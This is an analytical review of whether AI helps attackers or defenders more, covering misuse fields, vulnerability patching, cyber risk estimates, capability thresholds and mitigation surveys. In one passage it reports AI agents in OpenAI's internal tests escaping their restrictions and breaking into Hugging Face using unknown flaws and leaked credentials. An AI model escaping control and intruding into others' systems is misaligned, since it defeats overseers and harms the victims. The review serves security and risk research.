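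In all five fields, participants expected attackers to gain first, as cheap, fast and convincing content overwhelmed systems that already lacked staff and money. One child-safety expert said that the workload sometimes grew by a couple of hundred per cent a year while resources stayed flat. Participants expected defenders to catch up later by using AI to sort content, speed up investigations, write counter-messages and spare human moderators the worst images. Not everyone trusted companies to do this well. A harassment expert feared that AI would handle the obvious cases and leave the ambiguous ones to human moderators, whom managers would then fire because they were expensive and the posts they handled barely looked hateful.

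The fields differ a good deal in the details:

| Field | What attackers gain | What defenders can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Unlimited new images that existing systems don't recognise | A forced rebuilding of those systems, with AI helping to classify images and protect reviewers |
| Elections | Better fakes, added to an already overwhelming volume of falsehoods | Modest help, because judging political content is hard to automate |
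| Hate and harassment | More people able to attack, and more targets | More strain at first, then possibly a large gain if AI learns to judge context |
| Scams | Cheaper and more convincing scams | Similar savings, so roughly the same balance as before |
| Violent extremism | Help with propaganda, recruitment and planning | Ways to disrupt the same steps, at some risk to privacy |

The child-safety prediction has the clearest mechanism. Platforms find known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, called hashes, with those in a shared database. This worked because the same few hundred thousand images kept circulating. A newly generated image has no hash in the database, and an attacker with an image model can produce too many for a database to cover. Scam fighters, by contrast, already use AI against criminals who industrialised their work years ago. A framework that applied the same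 restriction to both fields would probably not suit either.

The evidence that attack comes first and defence later is weaker. Participants had seen many of the attacks themselves, but much of what they said about defence was hope, and the final exercise asked them for optimistic stories. Starting the day with attackers and ending it with optimistic stories may well have produced that sequence. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge a possible framing effect, though they think open discussion and the participants' expertise counterbalanced it. Each field also had only one group, so some of the differences in the table could come from who happened to attend.

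### A review that finds lasting advantages for attackers

*Emerging threats in AI* (2026), a systematic review in a Frontiers journal, reaches a firmer conclusion, reporting in its abstract that adversaries have "persistent advantages across most attack categories". The review covers 95 sources from 2012 to 2025 and sorts misuse into nine domains.

The survey's search terms included "artificial intelligence misuse", "AI security threats", "adversarial attacks" and "deepfakes". This search could easily have missed papers on how AI helps a bank stop fraud or a software maintainer fix code, and a collection mostly of papers about attacks can't show that attackers are ahead. Several of the survey's nine domains, such as bias, environmental damage and accidents, often involve no attacker.

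The review argues for the claim directly in only a few sentences near the end. It says that defences mostly react to known threats, rules vary between countries, and attackers have resources comparable to those of defenders. Comparable resources alone would not put either side ahead. The review also rates the effectiveness of 11 kinds of mitigation: three low to medium, five medium, two medium to high and one unknown. It doesn't explain how it chose these ratings, and they don't measure how much attackers gain.

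Some of the review's details also need checking. Its introduction cites a 2019 news story for deepfake fraud exceeding $25 million, but a later case study based on the same story gives the loss as $243,000. The review is more reliable when it discusses particular techniques, such as how attackers adapt to defences that train a model on known manipulated inputs, and how deepfake detectors fail on content from unfamiliar generators. Attackers seem to have had a lasting advantage in those two areas, but two areas are far fewer than "most attack categories".

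### Factors that tip the balance

Corsi and colleagues don't look for a single winner. They treat society as the party at risk and point out that the same system can favour attack in one application and defence in another. They identify six factors that influence the result:

- raw capability, meaning how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them;
- access, including who may use the system, what it costs and how finely users can control it;
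- adaptability, or how easily others can modify the system or transfer its abilities to a smaller one;
- release, meaning how the developer distributes the system and how readily people can build it into other products;
- safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and audits;
- social and political context, including regulation and international tension.

Corsi and colleagues use disinformation as an example. A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that convinces even professionals, and the same knowledge can help a fact-checker notice a subtle error. An open model lets a propagandist remove its filters, but it also lets a defender retrain a detector quickly when tactics change. Corsi and colleagues consider access a particularly strong lever because tight control limits what people can do with even a very capable system, though it limits defenders too.

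Most of the factors can help either attackers or defenders, so nobody can use the list to predict which side will gain until someone quantifies them. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the measurement to future work. For now, the list is most useful for checking whether an argument about the balance has left something out. An argument based only on a model's capability, for instance, omits five of the six factors.

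### How the balance changes with investment

Corsi and colleagues build on *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), in which Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when both sides invest more in the same technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the balance often moves towards attack at first and towards defence later. In a ground war, for example, small armies leave gaps along a border, and a few more soldiers on each side help the invader exploit them. The gaps close once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

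Software flaws can follow the same pattern. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that each side independently finds a share p of them. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it, the attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average. This number rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls toward zero as both come close to finding them all.

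In practice defenders don't fix every flaw before an attack. If they fix only a share q of the flaws they find, the number becomes 100 × p × (1 − q × p). The table shows the result for some invented values.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 80% | If they fix 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 58 |
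| 100% | 0 | 20 | 60 |

If defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, further improvement in flaw-finding helps attackers, however good it becomes. This result also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar models and find the same flaws, attackers know of no flaws that defenders have missed, and the outcome depends on whether defenders fix each flaw before attackers exploit it.

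### Who finds a flaw and who can fix it

AI has helped both attackers and defenders most with finding flaws. Defenders sometimes get the strongest models first, as Mozilla did with Claude Mythos Preview. Rescorla therefore thinks we can learn little from the Firefox result about defenders without such access. Researchers have already demonstrated similar abilities with open-weight models.

The ability to fix flaws is much less evenly spread than the ability to exploit them. An attacker can exploit a flaw in anyone's program, but usually only the maintainer can issue an official patch. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, notes that vendors control when patches are released and that customers would need different licence terms to make their own. He expects attackers to concentrate on old software in which defenders can find flaws but can't reliably patch them. Many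 widely used open-source projects have tiny budgets, and Brundage, in *Operation Patchlight*, calls their security a classic market failure. Brundage thinks AI could greatly improve patching but worries that nobody will deploy it at the necessary scale.

After a patch comes out, the owner of each machine still has to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software and have too few security staff. Well-equipped companies might use AI to prove mathematically that their code is free of certain errors, but this would help trailing-edge organisations little. A published patch can even leave them worse off, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw.

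The main reason for pessimism is the time it takes to find, disclose and patch flaws. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*, these steps are customarily done one at a time over weeks and months, and repairs lag behind AI-assisted discovery. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* accepts that AI also helps defenders write patches faster, but concludes that attackers gain more because of the limits of patching.

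Microsoft patched a record 570 vulnerabilities in one month and about 620 the next, which Schneier considers a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. The figures show that a large vendor can fix vulnerabilities at an unprecedented rate, but not how many customers installed the fixes or how many flaws remain.

### Whether defenders are ahead now

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period before advanced offensive abilities become widely available, in which AI can give defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* gives two reasons for the advantage. Defenders can let AI agents work directly on their own code, and they can use the newest models while attackers rely on open-weight ones.

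Both reasons apply much more to some defenders than to others. Anyone can read open-source code, so its maintainers can see no more of it than attackers can, and early access helps only the organisations that receive it. In a recent security drive at OpenAI, more than 250 people used the company's latest cyber model to find and fix flaws. A hospital or a water company can't organise a similar effort. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the argument. Two weeks after publishing its October proposals, it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for approved security teams.

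In a draft dated 26 July, Rescorla says that the current situation favours attackers and may continue to do so for some time. Attackers have tools similar to those of defenders, are likely to find the same flaws, and can exploit them before defenders deploy patches. Maintainers already say that several researchers using AI have reported the same flaw to them, which supports the claim that attackers and defenders will find the same flaws. Rescorla also discusses an objection from Holley, who wrote about Mozilla's results and argues that defects are finite, so defenders will eventually remove them. Rescorla accepts that this may be true in the end, but expects attackers to outpace defenders in the short term.

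AI could shorten that period by rewriting old programs in safer languages, which would remove whole classes of flaw. The developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used an Anthropic model to rewrite it in the language Rust in less than two weeks. Rescorla finds this promising but doubts that engineers can properly review so much new code, and considers the security of such rewrites an open question.

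The two positions conflict less than their headlines suggest, because OpenAI mainly describes what well-equipped defenders can do, while Rescorla describes software in general. A large vendor with early access may well be ahead of attackers while most of its customers are behind. For the internet as a whole, Rescorla's view seems somewhat better supported, since AI has sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities much more than the installation of patches. But Rescorla gives no measured patching times, and OpenAI notes that the curves in its chart of the window are neither measurements nor forecasts.

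### Measurements that could settle it

The most direct way to compare the gains would be to measure exposure, the number of machines that attackers could break into multiplied by the days they remain open. For each flaw, researchers would need to know when attackers first had a working exploit and when owners installed the fix. Suppose that a flaw affects a million machines, half of which are fixed on day 5 and half on day 40. If attackers have an exploit on day 10, total exposure is 15 million machine-days. Now suppose that AI gives attackers the exploit on day 2 and helps owners install every fix four days sooner, on days 1 and 36. The first half of the machines is then safe, but the second half is open for 34 days. Total exposure rises to 17 million machine-days, so attackers gained more than defenders even though both became faster.

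If exposure fell for both small and large organisations over a year of heavy AI use, that would support OpenAI's view. A rise would support Rescorla's, even with record numbers of patches. Dating the exploit would be the hardest part, because attackers keep their discoveries secret. Investigators could use the date of the first known attack instead, but this would underestimate exposure.

Holley's claim needs a different test. Each time a new model came out, researchers could use it to scan the same program after the maintainers had fixed everything the previous model found. If each model found fewer serious new flaws than the last, the program would be running out of them. If stronger models kept finding as many, defenders would have to keep scanning and fixing, and new code would add more flaws.

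It would also help to know how long defenders' head start lasts. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically been around six months to a year behind the leading closed models. Testing open-weight and closed models on the same flaw-finding tasks would measure the lag for that ability in particular. Holding back a model for six months helps defenders little if their users take five months to install the patches.

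None of these measurements would cover attacks that don't depend on a software flaw. During internal tests at OpenAI in 2026, AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman says in *The Defender's Window* that they combined previously unknown flaws with login details that had leaked online. Patching software doesn't stop an attacker from using a leaked password, so a full comparison would have to count break-ins of every kind and record how each one began.

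## How threat catalogues become risk estimates and capability thresholds

A catalogue of misuse can show that attackers benefit from AI, but it can't establish when a model has become too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. To decide that, a framework's writers need an estimate of harm and a capability threshold based on it. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to develop them, which is to group recorded misuse into typical attacks, find the resource-intensive steps in each, and test whether a model can reduce the resources those steps require.

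### From 12,000 attempts to seven kinds of attack

Researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. The data include requests that known hacking groups from more than 20 countries made to Gemini, Google's model. Many of the attempts were mundane, and an attempt did not have to lead to a successful attack to be included. Hackers asked about published software flaws, wanted more persuasive emails, or looked for ways to find sensitive documents in a large store of files. The collection is good evidence of what hackers want from AI, but it can't show how much damage they did with it.

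Rodriguez and colleagues also used breach investigations by Mandiant, Google's security firm, and a public database of major cyber incidents. They kept attack types that were common, caused serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. Seven types met these criteria:

- phishing;
- malware;
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website with traffic;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties;
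- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database;
- zero-day attacks;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page.

Some items on the list are whole attacks, and others are only one step in an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) started from this list in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, so its influence on their work is documented. They found that it didn't capture full sequences of events. Phishing, for example, may be only the way into a network. With help from security experts, they replaced the list with nine scenarios that each specify an attacker, a target and a method. In one, a skilled criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware.

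### Finding the costly steps

To find out where attackers spend their effort, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the working days and money that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase of these attacks without AI. They then converted the days to dollars at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

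| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation | Builds the malicious program | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Triggers a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the infected machines | 3 | 6% |
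| Actions on objectives | Steals or destroys data | 5 | 18% |

These averages imply a limit on how much any single ability can save an attacker. If AI made weaponisation free, the whole attack would still cost 64 per cent as much as before. If reconnaissance were also free, it would still cost about 45 per cent as much. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of breaking critical infrastructure. On these averages, AI would have to make five of the seven phases free to achieve that, so a test of one skill could hardly show that a model had reached the threshold.

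The calculation works only for attackers who could already complete every phase, not for a novice stuck at one. The cost figures also come from catastrophic attacks, several of them by governments, so they are a poor guide to an ordinary fraudster's budget.

### Testing a model on those steps

The next step was to test Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was experimental at the time, on 50 unpublished security puzzles from the company Pattern Labs. In each puzzle, the model had up to 30 commands to find a hidden piece of text. It solved 11 puzzles: both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

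The model succeeded in 40 per cent of tasks on avoiding detection and 30 per cent on developing malware, but only 11 per cent on reconnaissance and 6 per cent on exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that current AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that this model couldn't give them breakthrough abilities.

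That conclusion is now out of date. Results on Cybench, another set of 40 security puzzles, show how quickly models improved. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of them in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20 per cent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 55 and 60 per cent later that year. By November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) had reported that safety tests of leading models commonly find high-risk cyberattack abilities.

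The choice of test also affects how dangerous a model appears. For the best AI available in October 2025, Murray and colleagues used scores of 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench, which tests whether models can find, exploit or repair real flaws. The two scores came from different models, so the comparison is rough. Still, a rule requiring stronger safeguards at a score of 50 per cent would have applied under Cybench but not under BountyBench.

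### From a test score to a threshold

A score on a set of puzzles doesn't show how much less effort an attack takes with a model's help. A model that solves 30 per cent of malware tasks might save an expert a few hours or several weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted future tests to measure time, success, the skill a user needs and how easily the model can repeat a task against many targets, and to combine these measurements in a "cost differential score". So far they have published success rates and a chart of possible savings, but no threshold score that would trigger stronger safeguards.

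DeepMind's company framework has a cyber threshold, which a model crosses if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The paper mentions the framework as the basis for developing safeguards, but doesn't show that the 12,000 instances influenced the threshold.

Companies also set their thresholds at different points between a model's capabilities and the harm that results. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, while DeepMind's concern the resulting harm. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold but not DeepMind's. Jackson and colleagues criticise many companies for using vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and for treating a model just below a threshold as safe. OpenAI once proposed a clearer test, under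 which a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks, but later removed it for reasons Jackson and colleagues don't know.

Anterola and colleagues try to make thresholds comparable by converting them all into expected harm per year. For cybercrime, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in annual damage without AI, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. If a hypothetical framework allowed up to $1 billion of added damage a year, a model that raised cybercrime damage by 1 per cent would exceed the limit under the $500 billion estimate, which implies $5 billion of added damage, but not under the reported losses, which imply $166 million. They consider the reported losses a lower bound, which is surely right, but they also call their own inputs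 illustrative. When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

### Marginal risk

Any such estimate also needs a point of comparison. Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, after existing defences are counted. A chatbot that repeats a virus's description from an encyclopaedia adds almost none, however alarming the answer looks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step assessment of open-weight models:

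1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, with what resources and how.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then applied these steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. A study of targeted phishing, for instance, described the attackers clearly but didn't examine how well email services already block such messages. The exception was a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues of AI-generated child abuse material. It established that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the material on forums dedicated to sharing it, traced most of the computer-generated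 images to an open model, and examined the weaknesses of several defences.

Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. They chose one study for each kind of misuse, so "six of seven" is not a rate for the whole literature. Some of them worked at organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but they explain each rating in an appendix, so readers can check them.

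In their own assessments, marginal risk varied widely. They judged it low for automated flaw-finding because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models run on a laptop, and nobody can recall the copies.

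The February 2024 judgement on flaw-finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assumption is much weaker now that researchers have shown that open-weight models can be strong at finding flaws. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated it explicitly, readers can see which part of the assessment needs revisiting.

Marginal risk can also mislead when the comparison is with the previous AI model. Jackson and colleagues say that most company frameworks compare a new model with existing AI rather than with a world without AI, and they worry that this makes intolerable risks seem normal. If each new model is allowed to add 10 per cent to the risk from the one before, ten releases could multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though no single release looks alarming. A framework could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline from before AI. Kapoor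 and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't assess threats that nobody has thought of.

### A worked example

For a common crime such as phishing, the simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

Expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × loss per success

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 attackers each send 10,000 messages a year, 0.05 per cent of the messages succeed, and each victim loses $1,000. The attackers send 10 million messages and deceive 5,000 people, who lose $5 million in total.

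If AI doubles both the number of messages and the success rate, the loss quadruples from $5 million to $20 million, because the two effects multiply. If an email filter then stops 60 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded, the loss falls to $8 million, a net increase of $3 million over the original loss.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

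| Assumption | Before AI | With AI | With AI and filter | Net added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| AI also doubles the number of attackers | 5 | 40 | 16 | 11 |
| Only half the attackers can use the AI | 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 0 |
| AI triples the messages | 5 | 30 | 12 | 7 |
| AI doesn't change the success rate | 5 | 10 | 4 | −1 |
| Each victim loses $2,000 | 10 | 40 | 16 | 6 |
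| The filter stops 80% | 5 | 20 | 4 | −1 |

In the original example, the filter must stop 75 per cent of attacks to bring losses back to $5 million. Limiting access can achieve the same result with the weaker filter if it keeps half the attackers away from the AI.

If the filter works equally well on messages written by people, the marginal risk of the AI is $6 million rather than the net figure of $3 million. The filter alone would have cut the original loss from $5 million to $2 million, and the AI raises it to $8 million. The $3 million is the increase over the original loss, before either the AI or the filter, so it subtracts the filter's savings on messages written by people from the losses the AI adds. A company that quoted only that figure would be taking credit for savings from somebody else's filter.

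Murray and colleagues use the same four factors in their nine models, but they enter a range of possible values for each factor and run many simulations that draw from those ranges. This produces a range of possible losses instead of a single figure. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss. The factors responsible varied between scenarios, with AI sometimes bringing in more attackers and sometimes making each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

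### Splitting the success rate into parts

The success rate in the phishing example depends on whether a message looks convincing, gets past the filter and persuades someone to open it. Jackson and colleagues propose modelling such events with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and arrows show which nodes influence which others. Each node has a set of possible states, with probabilities that depend on the states of the nodes pointing to it.

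A small network, again with invented numbers, shows how the calculation works. AI raises the share of phishing messages that are of expert quality from 20 to 80 per cent. The filter lets through 30 per cent of expert messages and 10 per cent of ordinary ones. Employees open half of the expert messages that reach them and a tenth of the ordinary ones. Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives a 3.8 per cent chance that an employee opens a given phishing message without AI, and 12.2 per cent with it. If a better filter lets through 15 per cent of expert messages, the chance with AI falls to 6.2 per cent.

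The same network can also estimate the likely cause of an observed outcome. In the version without AI, an opened message has a 79 per cent chance of being an expert one, although only a fifth of all messages are. An investigator could use this kind of reasoning to find the most likely cause of a successful attack.

For real networks, Jackson and colleagues want to take the probabilities from past incidents, academic research, tests of AI models and expert opinion. They would count an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary observations, based on the expert's confidence. An estimate counted as 20 observations would matter a lot at first and very little after a few hundred real cases.

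Their phishing case study collects evidence that could go into a network. In one experiment, 54 per cent of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written, about the same as for messages by human experts and far above the 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms. An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and more than 1.1 million in the same quarter of 2025. Not all of the increase can be attributed to AI, because the period begins more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

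The resulting network is only an illustration. It connects nodes such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. It ends well before any money is lost and doesn't estimate whether a real model has crossed a threshold. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method yet for turning a test result into a probability. They add that simple networks often allow only two outcomes, success or failure, that companies may exaggerate phishing in industry reports to sell products, and that people have to keep updating both the structure and the numbers. They leave it to society to decide how much risk is tolerable.

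### Whether the numbers are worth having

The main objection to all these estimates is that the data are sparse. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often hide their losses. Murray and colleagues invited 43 security experts to estimate the effects of AI, but only nine agreed, and they covered just one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, a language model simulated five different experts. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten. One human expert's estimate for a risk factor with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

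Attackers also adapt. In the phishing example, they might rewrite their messages until the filter stops only 30 per cent, which would raise the net added loss from $3 million to $9 million. They could also avoid the filter by switching to phone calls. Murray and colleagues accept that analysts will have to revise or replace such models constantly.

Rare disasters are even harder to estimate, because one event can outweigh all the others. In the DeepMind study, the average cost of the final phase of an attack was $525,000, but it fell to $16,500 when SolarWinds was excluded. Suppose that phishing had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of starting a $10 billion disaster. This would add $10 million to the expected annual loss, twice the original estimate, and ten years without such a disaster would provide almost no evidence about whether the true chance was one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. In *Dark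 Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They think the main obstacle is that analysts haven't imagined many of the disasters to which they would need to assign probabilities.

Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which purely verbal assessments don't. Estimating is also unavoidable. A company that releases a model because its uplift is "not significant" has made a judgement about attackers, success rates and losses, but hasn't published the figures. If the judgement is wrong, outsiders can't tell which part was wrong.

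This reply seems to justify publishing estimates, but not treating them as binding. Stating a guess doesn't make it less accurate, but it can make it look more precise than it is. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at present. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores, and notes that one risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios. For frequent crimes such as phishing, an estimate is most useful for finding which assumption matters most, or how good a filter has to be. A threshold needs a wide safety margin if it depends on an input that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

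In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public predicted future losses from cybercrime, among other things. Researchers can compare such predictions with later figures and give more weight to the people who were most accurate, although they will have to wait much longer to score forecasts of rare catastrophes.

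### Scenarios and falsifiable predictions

Some researchers study rare events through a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that a failure has already happened and work out what could have caused it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, does this for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. It examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, outlines two hypothetical scenarios, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

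This approach needs no estimate of how many terrorists there are or how often they succeed. It can also direct attention to decisions someone could still change, such as how to release a model. But a vivid story may seem more likely than it is. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warned that policymakers were using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI, often instead of thinking about probabilities.

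Falsifiable predictions are a partial remedy because events could contradict them. But predictions about how the first major attack will happen can't be fully tested until there is one. Even then, all nine would be judged against a single event, and one unusual feature of that event could make several fail together. A government also can't use these predictions to work out how much to spend on prevention, because knowing how an attack would happen doesn't establish how likely it is.

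The focus on a single major event may also distract from smaller harms. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. The two views are compatible, since years of slightly better propaganda could precede one catastrophic attack, but they call for different evidence. Analysts could track the gradual change by counting propaganda and recruits each year, but they would have to look for warning signs of a catastrophe in tests, failed plots and near misses.

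## How surveys of mitigations sort safeguards

A framework has to specify which safeguards a developer must add when its model crosses a capability threshold. The framework's writers can choose from hundreds of published proposals, so researchers have begun to survey safeguards much as they survey threats. The way a survey groups safeguards influences who becomes responsible for each one. A survey organized by the stages of building an AI model would leave out the email filter in the phishing example, because an email provider runs the filter and may never have built a model. If the survey instead followed the steps of a phishing campaign, the filter would come between sending the message and opening it, and would clearly be the email provider's job.

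### Collecting 831 proposals

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has built a public collection of 831 proposed mitigations, described in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025). The mitigations come from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, academic reports and proposed legislation. The collection covers AI risk in general, so it includes carbon accounting and the structure of company boards as well as safeguards against misuse.

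Saeri and colleagues picked documents they judged important instead of running a fixed search. They began with documents they already knew, followed the references, and looked for more work by prominent authors and organisations. This is a sensible way to find the texts that people in the field discuss, but nobody can repeat it exactly, and it probably favours organisations that already cite one another. They call their scheme preliminary and recommend a systematic review.

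The researchers built an initial set of groups from four documents, tested it on a new document, and revised it to include whatever didn't fit. After three rounds, they had four categories and 23 subcategories, which covered 815 of the 831 mitigations (98 per cent).

| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory | Smallest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) | Staged deployment (8) |
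| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) | Conflict-of-interest protections (8) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) | Third-party access and user rights (19 each) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) | Model alignment (9) |

Many of the 16 leftovers were vague, such as "avoiding hype" and "safety-first culture". A more specific one was training a model so that modifying it for malicious purposes is prohibitively expensive. This is one of the few safeguards that could still apply to an open-weight model after its release. It seems to fit under model safety engineering, which covers technical protection against exploitation.

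### The ways of sorting they rejected

Saeri and colleagues tried five ways of grouping the mitigations:

- by stage of risk management, such as identifying a risk or reducing it;
- by stage in the life of an AI system, from design to use;
- by who designs, carries out or enforces the mitigation;
- by the risk it addresses;
- by whether it acts on the technology or on people's behaviour.

The scheme sorts mitigations by life stage and by technology versus behaviour, a combination that was kept because it accommodated the most mitigations. Coverage is a reasonable aim for a database, but someone assigning duties or looking for gaps needs other things from a scheme.

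Suppose a company checks whether a person asking for a software exploit really maintains the program. Grouping safeguards by risk-management stage places this check under risk reduction, with nearly every other safeguard listed. Grouping by actor assigns it to the AI developer and perhaps to the website that hosts the program, since the website's operator knows who the maintainers are. Grouping by risk places it with other defences against hacking, so a reader can see whether those defences leave any step of an attack uncovered. The scheme that Saeri and colleagues adopted classes it as access management, alongside acceptable-use policies. This category shows a company which internal process to set up but leaves out the hosting website.

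The project's earlier write-up, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), accepts that the other approaches could also be useful. Sorting by risk would be especially valuable for a dual-use framework, because a safeguard is hard to judge without a threat model. But only seven of the 13 documents explicitly linked their mitigations to risks, while two did so implicitly and four not at all. Saeri and colleagues call mapping mitigations to risks a critical next step.

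### Common and rare proposals

Testing and auditing, together with risk management, account for 252 of the 831 mitigations, or 30 per cent. These activities mostly help an organisation decide what to do. For example, a test can show that a model writes working exploits, but the developer must then act to keep them from criminals. Access management, which restricts criminals directly, has 23 entries.

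The rarest subcategories, with eight to 11 entries each, are conflict-of-interest protections, staged deployment, model alignment, whistleblower protection and environmental impact. Model alignment means training a model to follow human values and intentions, which includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The MIT AI Risk Initiative singles out alignment as rarely mentioned, although it considers alignment fundamentally important to preventing catastrophes.

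The numbers depend heavily on how each document divides its advice, because a document that splits one duty into ten small steps gets ten entries. NIST's generative AI profile supplied 203 mitigations, nearly a quarter of the total, and the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI supplied 16, but this gap doesn't measure how much more NIST recommends. Counting the documents that mention a subcategory avoids this problem, but with only 13 documents the differences are small. Saeri and colleagues warn that frequency doesn't necessarily reflect importance or adoption.

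### "Risk management" and "red teaming"

All 13 documents recommend risk management, but the term covers very different activities. The entries under this heading include assessing whether a laboratory's safety framework is adequate, analysing how the parts of a system could interact to cause an accident, and updating an organisation's checks before it buys AI software. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is concerned that an organisation could take nearly any action that identifies or reduces a risk and claim to have met the requirement.

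Some experts are also unsure about the term "enterprise risk management". Schuett and colleagues, whose 2023 questionnaire is one of the 13 documents, asked leaders from AI companies, academia and civil society about 50 safety practices. Enterprise risk management drew the most "I don't know" answers, at 26 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues report the same problem with "red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One company may pay outside hackers to spend a month trying to get round a model's refusals, while another asks its own staff to try a few hundred prompts. The evidence of confusion is weaker here because the paper relies mainly on earlier research by Feffer and colleagues and analyses only risk management in detail. A framework can avoid this confusion with both terms by specifying who must do the work, what they must try, and what happens if they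 find a problem.

### Sorting what people did after incidents

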